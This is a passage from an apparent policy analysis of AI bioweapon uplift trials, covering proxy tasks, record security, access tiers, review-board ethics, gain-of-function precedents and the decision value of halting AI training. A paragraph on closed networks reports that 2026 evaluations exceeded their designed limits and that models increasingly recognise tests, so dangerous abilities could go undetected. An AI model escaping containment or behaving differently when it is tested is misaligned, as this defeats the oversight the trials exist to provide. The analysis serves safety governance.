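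An outside ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment. The trial also had a biosafety committee, which normally checks whether laboratory work is safe for staff and the surrounding area. Neither kind of body specialises in information hazards. A ten-member advisory board handled those hazards. It weighed the risks of publishing, advised on the trial's design and authorised publication.

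Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. But the arrangement gave the industry a say in whether a result about its own products was published. This conflict of interest would be much more serious if the result could halt those companies' training, because the board could use its power to block papers for safety reasons to block an unwelcome result. A halt rule could avoid this by requiring that the result go straight to the regulator and letting the board decide only how much detail to publish.

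Because their tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues were also able to publish the standards for success, the statistical plan and the analysis code, so outsiders can check much of their reasoning. With a dangerous task, they would probably have had to withhold at least the standards.

### Closer proxies predict better and teach more

A proxy task predicts performance on a dangerous task because both require some of the same skills. Participants who practise those skills on the proxy can also use them on the dangerous task.

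Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of success at each. Practising a step, even on a harmless version, raises the chance to 80%. Suppose also that the model multiplies the chance of success at each step by a factor between 1 and 1.5, and that researchers learn the true factor only for the steps the proxy shares. All these figures are invented.

| Steps the proxy shares | Participant's later chance of completing the dangerous project | How many times higher the true risk ratio could be than the measured one |
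|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 26 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 4.2% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 1 |

Suppose the halt threshold is a risk ratio of 5. If a five-step proxy gives a ratio of 1.5, the true ratio for the whole project could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.4, so the result can't show whether it exceeds the threshold. If an eight-step proxy gave the same ratio, the true one would be between 1.5 and 3.4, which is below the threshold, but participants would leave about four times as likely to succeed at the dangerous project.

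A weaker model doesn't need such a close proxy. If cheaper tests had shown that a model multiplied the chance of success at any step by at most 1.1, five untested steps could multiply the overall ratio by only 1.6. A five-step proxy might then be good enough. This supports premise 4 in a way the earlier calculations did not: as a model improves, researchers need tasks that resemble the dangerous work more closely, so each participant learns more of it.

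Researchers can reduce the trade-off by building the proxy from techniques universities already teach and omitting the few steps that only weapons work requires.

Unfortunately, the model's effect on those steps may be the hardest to predict from a proxy. Harmless techniques have plenty of online tutorials, which help the control arm. Reliable public advice on a dangerous step may be scarcer, so a model could give a larger advantage there than on the proxy. It could also give a smaller one if the model had less public material to learn from. Comparing the proxy with the dangerous task would require running the trial the proxy was meant to replace.

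People who have run uplift studies told interviewers for *STREAM (ChemBio)* that it is difficult to build a good proxy and to tell how good it is. Many of them highly doubted that tasks done only on paper or at a computer could stand in for real threats. A laboratory proxy tests manual skill but leaves out the dangerous knowledge, while a written weapons plan tests that knowledge but not manual skill. Using both would cover more of the problem, but researchers would still have to guess how often a person who was good at one would be good at the other.

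One practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested that, before the trial starts, experts and decision-makers be surveyed about a proxy's quality and the implications of each possible result be registered. This would make it harder for a developer facing a halt to dismiss the task as unrealistic after seeing the result, though it wouldn't make the proxy more accurate.

### Splitting a workflow

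Hong and colleagues also separated the tasks. Staff supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt the later task. The separation produced more data on later steps, and nobody worked through a complete project.

A stricter split would give each stage to different people, so that nobody practised them all. Suppose a project has three stages, and a trial raises a participant's chance of success at a stage from 10% to 50%. Practising all three stages would raise a participant's chance of completing the project from 0.1% to 12.5%, while practising one would raise it to 0.5%. The split would therefore cut the gain per participant from 12.4 percentage points to 0.4. Even if the split trial needed three times as many people, its participant hazard would be about a tenth as large.

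Most of this protection disappears if participants share what they learned. Three former participants, one from each stage, would together have a 12.5% chance. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recruiting people from one organisation makes it easier for them to help each other, which is already a problem for the evidence. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed staggered schedules and dispersed recruitment to stop the treated and control arms from mixing. The same measures would make it harder for people working on different stages to meet.

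Splitting a task into stages protects the records less, because the research team still holds material from every stage, and a thief who gets all of it can reassemble them. The team would have to store the stages separately, with different people in charge of each.

Researchers also learn less about the whole project from a split trial, because multiplying success rates from separate stages can be misleading, as the Active Site results show. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, so those who produced the virus needed only to succeed at the DNA task to complete the core sequence. In the control arm, 18.4% succeeded at the DNA task and 11.8% produced the virus. If different people had done these two tasks, researchers would have multiplied the rates and estimated that 2.2% of people could do both. The actual figure was 6.6%, because the same people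 tended to succeed at both.

The same multiplication gives 2.8% for the treated arm, where the actual rate was 5.2%. The estimated risk ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79, so splitting the work between people could have reversed the direction of the trial's main result. With so few successes in either arm, neither ratio is a reliable estimate of the model's effect.

Splitting a project into stages can also hide uplift that accumulates across them. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 at each of five stages, no single stage looks alarming, but the chance of completing the whole project rises by a factor of about 2.5. A halt rule must therefore specify whether its threshold applies to one stage or to the whole project.

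Multiplying the results from separate stages doesn't measure how much a model helps people set up a laboratory, obtain materials or turn the product of one stage into the starting point of the next. Active Site's participants didn't have to do any of these things. Suppose a model triples a novice's chance of managing those parts of the work. If it also gives the ratio of 2.5 across the five stages, the true ratio is about 7.5, three times what the split trial would suggest. Researchers could measure some of this help by having one group complete a whole workflow with harmless materials, and testing only the more sensitive steps in pieces. They would then have to assume that a model helps people join harmless stages about as much as dangerous ones.

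### Devices and networks

Records begin to accumulate when a participant types the first question. At Active Site, participants used laptops and phones that the trial supplied. Network and device controls blocked email and messaging apps, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. Hong and colleagues used these controls to stop participants from getting outside help, and the controls also made it harder to send material out.

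Ordinary use of the internet can still disclose a dangerous task. A control participant who types part of the task into a search engine gives that text to the search company, and a treated participant's prompts normally go to the company that runs the model. This hardly mattered for Active Site's harmless tasks. For a dangerous task, a trial team could run the model on a closed network and give both arms a stored copy of part of the web. But the copy would lack some pages a real attacker might find, so the control arm might do worse and the trial might overstate uplift.

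A closed network would also help keep the model being tested the same throughout a trial. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies changed models during studies, sometimes without saying so. One proposed remedy is to give researchers a fixed version of the model inside a secure environment, which would also keep the transcripts in one place.

However, closed networks can fail. In 2026, several AI evaluations went beyond the limits their designers had set, so a team testing a capable model shouldn't assume its network is closed until that has been independently checked. The model may also recognise a sealed environment as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A trial in which people ask ordinary, muddled questions for weeks is probably harder to recognise than a benchmark,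 but the risk is another reason to keep the working conditions natural.

Logging helps a team detect copying and, after a leak, work out what was taken, but it also creates another copy of the material. Hong and colleagues stored test results in a research database and kept participants' notebooks in Google Drive. That is reasonable for notes on harmless tasks, but if the files held graded weapons plans, a thief might need only one staff member's password to get them.

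### Separating the graders

Active Site's blinding procedures show how a team can divide up information. To keep assessors from knowing which arm a sample came from, Active Site gave each participant a random identifier for submitting samples and a separate pseudonym for daily use. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone assessed them. These steps would also have made leaked results harder to connect to participants.

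A team could apply the same idea to the plans by giving each grader only one part of each plan. Suppose a plan has six parts and each grader has a 0.1% chance of leaking what they see. If one grader reads everything, the chance that the entire plan leaks is 0.1%. If six graders read one part each, the chance that at least one part leaks rises to about 0.6%, but the chance that all six parts leak is close to zero, provided that the leaks are independent. They would not be independent if all six graders saved their files on the same server.

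Graders who see only parts of a plan can't judge whether the parts fit together. A plan could score well on all six parts and still fail because one contradicts another. At least one trusted person would need to read complete plans, perhaps only those with high scores on every part. Those plans would also do the most damage if leaked, so that person should read them at the site and take nothing away.

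### Who can see the records, and for how long

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees regarded documentation as a question of how much detail to give to whom, not a choice between openness and secrecy. They proposed tiered access, in which more sensitive records are open to fewer people. Applied to a weapons uplift trial, a scheme might look like this:

| Who has access | Records | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
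| Anyone | Overall result and its uncertainty, number and background of participants, version of the model | None |
| Vetted outside researchers | Scores for each stage, general task descriptions, redacted examples | Signed agreement and copies traceable to each reader |
| A few people at one site | Transcripts, complete plans, individual grades, grading guides | Nothing leaves the site |

AI companies already run something similar for their models. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI runs a biodefence programme for vetted developers, and Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September 2026. These programmes show that companies can process applications and verify applicants' identities. But while a company can stop a user it no longer trusts from accessing a model on its own servers, nobody can recall a file that a reader has downloaded. The most sensitive tier should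 therefore allow reading only on site.

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who can read the records and the length of time the records are kept. Suppose each person with access has a 0.05% chance per year of causing a leak, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. The chance of a leak is then 4.9% if 20 people have access for five years, and 0.25% if five people have access for one year.

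That is a large improvement, but still well above about 1 in 13,000, the level at which the records would be no more hazardous than the participants in the earlier example. At the same invented rate, reaching that level would mean limiting access to two people for four weeks, and grading alone would probably take longer. So in a trial with high uplift and a dangerous task, the records may still be a larger hazard than the participants, even with good access controls.

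Deleting records early lowers the risk further but destroys evidence. SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the errors at Active Site appeared about 15 months after the trial ended, and would have been impossible if the team had deleted the transcripts and notebooks after a year.

A compromise is to extract what researchers need and then delete the original. To protect their interviewees, Paskov and colleagues transcribed the interview recordings, removed identifying details from the transcripts and deleted the recordings. A trial could likewise code each error by type and then delete the text that contained it. Later researchers could use the codes, but they could not look for errors that nobody had thought to code.

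A halt is a further reason to keep records, because a developer ordered to stop training would want to challenge the result, and a regulator would need the original plans and grades to defend it. If the team deleted these too soon, nobody could correct a mistaken halt or a mistaken decision to continue. The team should probably delete the most dangerous files soon after the last appeal. The agreement should set a date for that appeal, or a long dispute would keep the files in existence indefinitely.

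Governments can also classify records, which adds criminal penalties for leaks and established rules for storage. In the US, classification generally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own trial would not qualify automatically. Classification would also exclude most of the scientists who might notice a flaw in the trial, which is a considerable drawback when the result could stop an industry.

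### What researchers publish and withhold

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed attempt to set out what a public report should contain. It lists 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under these criteria, developers should explain which threat a test addresses and what score would indicate a dangerous ability, and state whether they fixed that score in advance. They should identify the model version and any active safeguards, describe how graders worked and how often they agreed, and disclose notable internal disagreements about what the results mean.

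The standard allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Every report should contain a sample question and answer, but the developer may black out the dangerous parts. The standard's example removes the name of the pathogen and about 600 words of the procedure, but leaves enough to show how difficult the question is. It also reveals that the missing passage has four steps. That is harmless in an invented example, but a real report could give away the outline of a method in the same way.

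The first version covers benchmarks and states that meeting its criteria isn't sufficient for an uplift study. An appendix gives provisional advice for such studies. It advises researchers to explain how they chose the task, whom they recruited, what training in AI the participants had, and which models and tools were used. It also advises them to disclose as much about the task as the information hazard permits, but leaves them to decide how much that is.

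The standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a report can also meet every criterion while describing a bad test. A halt rule therefore needs more than an outside body's statement that it has seen the missing details. The body would need to check whether the task was a reasonable proxy, re-grade a sample of answers and confirm the calculation. Otherwise the public would have to trust the developer on the points it had withheld.

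Some trials will never have a public report. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected no public report for three of their 16 studies. The real share may be higher, because only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Paskov and colleagues think limits on what company staff may disclose kept others from taking part.

If researchers are more likely to withhold a trial when uplift is high, the published record will make models look safer than they are. Suppose 13 published trials average a risk ratio of 1.2 and three secret ones average 3. The true average is then about 1.5, and readers of the published trials miss the most important results. Paskov and colleagues don't report how much uplift the three unpublished studies found, and commercial reasons may explain some of the secrecy. But this possible bias is a reason not to take much comfort from the low ratios published so far.

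Publishing the headline result of every trial would largely remove the bias, usually at little risk. One interviewee said that contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a company for access to its models may not be able to insist on that right. A halt agreement could count only trials whose headline results are published.

### What government sites could add

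A government site could offer secure buildings, staff who already have clearances, and experience with dangerous biological material. It would also have less to gain than a developer from a finding of low uplift. The small trial at Los Alamos showed that a government laboratory can host an uplift study, but that trial did not include a dangerous task.

In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government will provide £100 million, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports a second objective, ensuring that AI doesn't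 help anyone build a biological weapon. Uplift trials would fit that objective, but the announcement doesn't mention them, and Eastern Eye notes that details of the lab's remit have yet to emerge.

The lab would have some advantages as a host. It will bring together specialists in AI and biology, and both companies have promised it trusted access to their models. It also plans to work with the UK's national biosecurity centres, a network receiving £1 billion of government investment, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. With access to those centres, the lab might not have to build its own secure laboratories.

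The lab's funding is a disadvantage because the two companies' contributions could be worth twice as much as the government's, and a trial that led to a halt would stop those companies from training new models. Credits are less valuable to a lab than cash, and the companies' support doesn't mean they would control its findings. Still, a lab that depends on access to a company's models has a reason to avoid offending that company. The lab will also be an independent non-profit, so it isn't clear whether government secrecy rules would cover its records.

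The UK's AI Security Institute may be a better choice to run the trials. It already evaluates advanced models, and *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly does so. The same announcement gives it another £120 million. The institute could design the trial and keep the records, and the biosecurity lab could supply scientific advice and graders.

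Using one national site would mean fewer copies of the records and fewer people with access to them. But it would put the most dangerous records in one place, where a single breach could expose several trials. Keeping each trial on a separate system, and deleting its most sensitive files before the next trial begins, would limit the damage.

Getting other governments to trust the result may be harder. If a halt agreement covered developers in several countries, a government might not accept a secret British result as grounds for stopping its own companies' training. Sending the full records to every member would make a leak much more likely. It would be safer for each member to send one or two vetted experts to the site, where they could read the plans, check the grades and report home only whether they agreed with the result.

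## Whether a trial near the threshold can be justified

Vetting and containment reduce the hazard of an uplift trial but rarely remove it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining hazard is acceptable. Most research ethics rules protect participants, but the main danger in an uplift trial is to people outside the trial.

### People who cannot consent

Adults can consent to risks for the sake of research. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) reports that research regulations around the world set no upper limit on those risks, although most review committees regard some as too high. But participants' consent does little to justify an uplift trial, because the trial puts them in little danger. The people who might die in an attack by a former participant have not consented, and researchers can't ask them because nobody knows who they would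 be.

Ethicists call this third-party risk, and it also arises in medical research. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medicine so that researchers can see whether the virus stays under control, and they may infect their sexual partners while they are off it. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (2019) introduces papers on this problem, including a case in which a partner became infected. Partners usually don't know about the risk, and the study offers them no direct benefit. Eyal (2019) writes in *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* that it is still unsettled what researchers owe them. In the meantime, he proposes a "low-hanging fruit" approach, a name that suggests starting with the protections that are easiest to provide.

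HIV researchers have some easy ways to protect people outside the trial, such as counselling participants about safer sex. A team running an uplift trial has no similar way to protect a stranger whom a participant might attack years later, so it can only change the trial itself.

*Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) separates process-related risks, which arise from carrying out a study, from outcome-related risks, which arise from its findings. In an uplift trial, participants' new skills and leaked transcripts are process-related risks, and would be dangerous even if nobody analysed the results. The news that a model gives strong help is an outcome-related risk, and is usually less dangerous than the transcripts or graded answers. Researchers can therefore reduce most of the hazard without suppressing the result.

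### The review-board rule

In the US, an institutional review board decides whether research on people may go ahead. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board must find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefits they receive and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same rule, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

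A board can therefore give an uplift trial credit for showing whether training should stop, but it should not count the harm if someone later uses the trial's findings in an attack. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers harm from a participant who misuses what they learned, because "knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the findings rather than a participant's new skills.

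The fullest official advice on this question is *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary but whose recommendations are not law. The committee recommends that boards try to minimise direct risks to people outside a study and take responsibility for those who don't know about a risk and can't protect themselves. The potential victims of a biological attack fit that description.

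But SACHRP also advises boards to leave out harms that are "causally remote", meaning they depend on a chain of later events, even if they are foreseeable. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The board should consider whether the study would stigmatise the families, but not whether it might lead the authorities to put them under surveillance. An attack by a former participant would require a decision to attack, the right materials and success at several difficult steps, so a board that followed this advice would probably leave it out.

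SACHRP also recommends that boards review risks to outsiders only when they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. That test works badly for catastrophes. In the earlier illustrative trial with a tenfold risk ratio, the records added 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ expected attacks. If each attack killed a million people, that would be 450 expected deaths. In a population of 8 billion, each person's added risk of death would be about one in 18 million, which a board could call minimal. But a board would be very unlikely to approve a drug trial that it expected to kill 450 bystanders.

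### Who else could weigh the risk

Hausman argues that review boards are the wrong bodies to protect third parties, disagreeing with an earlier paper by Resnik and Sharp. Third-party risks require general policies, which local boards cannot make or coordinate. Experiments without human participants can endanger the public too, and review boards don't see them. Protecting outsiders can conflict with protecting participants. And a board used to checking for consent might apply the same standards to people who cannot consent and need stricter protection.

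He describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to decide whether surgeons could transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board considered only the risk to the patient, and only after it was assured that others knew about the risk to the public.

A board reviewing an uplift trial might not know whom to alert. SACHRP suggests relying on specialist bodies such as biosafety committees, but these deal mainly with physical exposure to biological material. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, surveys the US rules for biological research and finds that most apply only to federally funded work. Among the main programmes she lists, only the Federal Select Agent Program also applies to work without federal funding, and its rules don't cover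 people who only write plans. As of late 2024, a company could therefore pay for a trial in which novices wrote weapons plans with an unsafeguarded model, and probably no public body would have had a duty to weigh the danger to outsiders.

Hong and colleagues filled this gap for the Active Site trial with an advisory board of their own. Researchers who choose their own advisers can get good advice, but this arrangement gives the public no say. Hausman thinks the people at risk should have a say, through representative institutions that set general rules on which research may go ahead.

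### The dispute over more dangerous pathogens

The closest well-developed debate is about gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published work on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that the work addressed whether H5N1 could evolve naturally into a pandemic strain. Critics feared that the experiments could cause a pandemic, either through an accident or by showing someone how to make a dangerous strain. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some of it.

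Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base their case against such experiments on two tests in the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of research ethics. The risk of an experiment must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem it addresses, and the benefit must be one that safer methods cannot provide. The code covers risks to participants, but they argue that its principles apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the public.

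They estimate that high-containment laboratories in the US have two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, so ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They also cite an estimate that a flu infection acquired in a laboratory has at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. At 10%, the ten laboratories would have an almost 2% chance of starting a major outbreak over the ten years.

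Lipsitch and Galvani also doubt the benefits. Supporters hoped the experiments would show which mutations to watch for in wild birds, but most of the H5N1 sequences in a leading public database were over eight months old when they were added. The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of dangerous mutations might not predict much. Studies of single viral proteins, which can't infect anyone, would be safer and could cover more variants.

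Selgelid reports several replies. Casadevall and colleagues argued that only the ferret experiments could show with certainty that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals. Critics had objected that ferrets may not predict what happens in people, and Imperiale and Casadevall replied that, if so, there is also less reason to fear the new strains. Fouchier calculated that, given his precautions, an accident in his research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had started from the same data and estimated one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of laboratory work, a rate more than a million times higher.

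An uplift trial would be even harder to assess. The pathogen estimates at least used records of laboratory accidents, whereas the trial's hazard depends on deliberate misuse, for which there are almost no records. But a trial that uses harmless materials could lead to an outbreak only if someone deliberately used what it left behind.

Imperiale and Casadevall's reply applies almost unchanged to uplift trials, because the most predictive proxy tasks also tend to teach participants the most. A critic who calls a trial dangerous because of what participants learn can't consistently call it uninformative too, although a leaked grading guide could still be dangerous whatever the trial showed.

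The dispute also shows that the benefit of risky research depends on what other people do with it. A warning from a ferret experiment helps only if someone is monitoring wild birds in time to act on it, just as a trial that finds high uplift helps only if developers then stop training. Endangering the public to measure uplift near the threshold is therefore much harder to justify without a halt rule that developers will obey.

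### A ban once serious uplift is expected

One position is that researchers should not run a weapons uplift trial once they expect the model to give serious help. The people at risk have not consented, gain no special benefit and can't avoid the danger. The researchers would also create the danger themselves by giving participants that help. Many people consider that worse than failing to prevent a danger someone else created.

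The best argument for a ban is that the trial may be unnecessary, because evidence of danger strong enough to forbid it may also be strong enough to stop training. Running the trial would then add risk just to confirm a danger that everyone was already prepared to act on.

Without that second step, a ban could let a developer avoid a halt just by predicting serious uplift, because that prediction would make the trial that could trigger the halt impermissible. The ban therefore makes sense only if the prediction itself has consequences for training.

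A ban also requires a line between serious and tolerable uplift, although the participant hazard rises smoothly with uplift. Selgelid avoids such a line in his framework for pathogen research by judging each study on eight dimensions, including the importance of the question, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit. On this view, a trial becomes harder to justify as uplift rises, but no particular level of uplift makes it wrong.

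### Testing because a blind decision is worse

The opposite position is that the trial exposes a few dozen people to dangerous help, while a wrong decision to continue could expose millions.

On the earlier illustrative figures, a release could be much more hazardous than a trial. Suppose a company releases a model with a tenfold risk ratio to 10 million users, and one user in 100,000 attempts an attack. The model raises each of these 100 attackers' chance of success by 0.009, which adds 0.9 expected successful attacks. If safeguards keep 99% of the attackers from getting dangerous help, the release adds 0.009. The trial adds about 0.00045, nearly all of it from records, so the release is about 20 times as hazardous. The two would be equally hazardous only if the safeguards stopped 99.95% of attackers from getting that help.

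This comparison is persuasive only if the company would have continued training without the trial. If it would have stopped, the trial prevents no attacks. It can only show that the halt was unnecessary, so the case for running it depends on what would be lost by halting needlessly.

Adding up expected attacks also leaves out who bears the risk. If a needless halt would mainly hurt a developer and its customers, a trial to avoid that halt puts strangers at risk to benefit people who are not in the same danger. Selgelid counts such a mismatch against pathogen research. The mismatch matters less if the developer's model would have brought wide benefits, such as new medicines.

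### Harmless tasks and outside approval

A middle position would allow the trial if the task is harmless and an independent body approves it. Vaccaro and colleagues support the first condition, arguing that researchers should use proxies because directly measuring how well people perform harmful tasks raises clear ethical and security concerns. They would accept a proxy only if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks not used to build the prediction. A proxy that barely met this standard would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a weak basis for deciding whether to stop an industry.

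US guidance on funding risky pathogen research offers a model for the second condition. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) lists the guidance's principles. Independent experts must find the project scientifically sound, the benefits to society must justify the risks, and the institution must be able to work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches. There must also be no equally effective but less risky way "to address the same question".

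An uplift trial would meet that last requirement too easily, because no benchmark or expert survey can measure how much the model helps people as well as a trial can. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises the corresponding requirement in a later US framework because a different experiment may promote the same values. Lipsitch and Galvani likewise ask whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health, even if it answers a different question. The body approving an uplift trial should ask whether there is a safer way to make a good decision about the halt.

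The guidance allows the independent review to take place inside an institution. An internal review would be too weak for a trial whose result could stop the developer's own training. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes arrange an independent review of each study's methods before data collection begins. The institutes could also decide whether the risk to outsiders is acceptable, under rules set by a legislature.

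These conditions are a sensible default, because a harmless task removes much of the hazard and outside approval gives the public some say. But a model may be so close to the threshold that no harmless task can show whether it has crossed it. The approving body must then either refuse the trial or allow a more dangerous one, and the right choice depends on how valuable the answer would be.

### When the answer is worth most

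The value of a trial can be calculated from the mistakes it would prevent. Let π be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Without a trial, a regulator can make one of two choices:

- Halt training, which is a mistake if the model is below the threshold. The expected cost is (1 − π) × the cost of a needless halt.
- Let training continue, which is a mistake if the model has crossed it. The expected cost is π × the cost of a missed crossing.

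A sensible regulator would choose whichever has the lower expected cost. A perfect trial would prevent both mistakes, so its value is the cost that the regulator would otherwise have accepted:

min((1 − π) × cost of a needless halt, π × cost of a missed crossing)

As an invented example, suppose a needless halt does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 9. Halting and continuing have the same expected harm when π is 0.1, and the trial is worth the most there, at 0.9. It is worth 0.5 when π is 0.5, and only 0.1 when π is 0.9, because the regulator would halt training anyway and would probably be right.

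So if missing a crossing is the worse mistake, the trial is most valuable while the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. This counts against premise 4, that the trial fails when it is most needed. At π = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the participants would be getting help from a model below the threshold.

The calculation also implies that trials are hardest to defend when π is above 0.1. The regulator would then halt training without a trial, so a trial is useful only if it shows that the model has not crossed the threshold. If the model has crossed it, participants receive dangerous help and the decision stays the same. When π is below 0.1, the regulator would otherwise let training continue, so a trial is useful if it finds a crossing.

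We can subtract the trial's own hazard from its value. In the earlier comparison, the trial was about one-twentieth as hazardous as releasing the model. Suppose, then, that the trial does 0.45 units of harm if the model has crossed the threshold, which is one-twentieth of the harm from a missed crossing. If the model hasn't crossed, suppose the trial does 0.02 units of harm, about 22 times less, as in the earlier example with a risk ratio of 1.4. At π = 0.1, the trial's expected harm is 0.06, far below its value of 0.9. At π = 0.9, its expected harm is 0.41 and its value is only 0.1. The trial stops being worthwhile when π passes about 0.69.

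A regulator could only estimate π, from benchmarks or from trials of earlier models, and might easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The decision to test doesn't require much precision here, because a perfect trial is worth 0.45 at π = 0.05 and 0.7 at π = 0.3, well above its expected cost in both cases.

### Imperfect trials

Because real trials produce errors, the table compares a perfect trial with one that misses 10% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of models below the threshold. The last column shows a perfect trial with the losses reversed, so that a needless halt has a loss of 9 and a missed crossing has a loss of 1. All of these values are before subtracting the trial's own hazard.

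| Chance of a crossing (π) | Perfect trial, miss costs 9 | Trial with 10% errors, miss costs 9 | Perfect trial, needless halt costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Even without counting its own hazard, the imperfect trial has no value once π reaches 0.5. At that point, a model it clears still has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and at that probability halting and continuing have the same expected loss. At any higher π, the regulator should halt training even after a reassuring result, so there is no reason to run the trial. Counting the hazard, the trial stops being worthwhile at a π of about 0.39, compared with 0.69 for the perfect trial.

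Small trials are worth much less. Suppose a trial had a 36% chance of detecting a crossing, about the same as the chance Hong and colleagues' trial had of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would be worth 0.28 instead of 0.9 at π = 0.1, and nothing above about π = 0.14. A trial that small could hardly ever justify letting training continue if the model already looked dangerous.

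The statistical standard matters for the same reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also miss more crossings unless the trial recruited more people. The stricter level is reasonable for a scientific journal, where a false claim can mislead other researchers for years, but it is a poor choice for a halt rule if a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a needless halt.

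Recruiting more people would reduce both kinds of error but raise the participant hazard. This is another reason to test early, while a smaller trial is enough.

### Reversed costs and rivals who demand proof

If a needless halt is the worse mistake, the trial is worth most when a crossing is likely. For example, swapping the losses assigned to the two mistakes puts the trial's peak value at π = 0.9, where participants will almost certainly receive help above the threshold. With equal losses, the peak is at π = 0.5. A halt could do great harm if, for example, it delayed important medicines or proved difficult to reverse.

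The trial may still be permissible if a missed crossing does little harm compared with a needless halt. If running the trial again does one-twentieth as much harm as a missed crossing, its harm is 0.05 and its value is 0.9 at π = 0.9. The trial would be most valuable when it was most hazardous, but its value would still far exceed its hazard. The victims' lack of consent would remain an objection.

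The case is more difficult if a halt works only when several developers or governments join it, and some refuse until a trial shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Halting on suspicion is then no longer an option. Without a trial, training continues whatever the value of π, and the expected loss is 9π. A perfect trial that persuaded everyone would be worth 0.9 at π = 0.1, 4.5 at π = 0.5 and 8.1 at π = 0.9.

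In this case, the trial's value and its hazard rise together, so premise 4 is right about when the trial is most needed. Everyone might privately believe that the model is dangerous and still have to give dozens of people its help to convince the last rival. On expected losses alone, the trial would be easy to justify even at π = 0.9. But it would endanger people only because the rival refused to accept weaker evidence.

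A rival could also keep raising its standard of proof. It might reject a proxy task as unrealistic, a small sample as inconclusive, or a secret result as untrustworthy. Meeting these objections would require a more realistic, larger or more widely shared trial, and those changes increase the hazard most.

Reversing the burden of proof would remove this pressure. If training had to stop unless a trial cleared the model, a perfect trial would be worth (1 − π) × 1, or 0.9 at π = 0.1 and 0.1 at π = 0.9. Developers would have the most reason to test models that were probably safe. But until someone had run a trial, which might take months, the rule would also halt training on models that almost nobody considered dangerous.

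A halt agreement could instead require its members to accept a precautionary finding, which treats the threshold as crossed when the evidence can't rule it out. They would have to agree on what evidence was enough before any of them knew whose model the finding would stop.

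## Stopping a trial early, or deciding without one

Researchers can limit the hazard of an uplift trial by stopping it as soon as participants reach a dangerous level of success. They can also avoid much of the hazard by relying on safer evidence, or by acting before they know how much uplift the model provides.

### How medical trials stop early

In a large drug trial, an independent monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is running. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians, can compare the arms even though the researchers treating the patients cannot. They may recommend stopping if the drug is harming people, if it works so well that withholding it from the control arm would be wrong, or if the trial has little chance of giving a clear answer.

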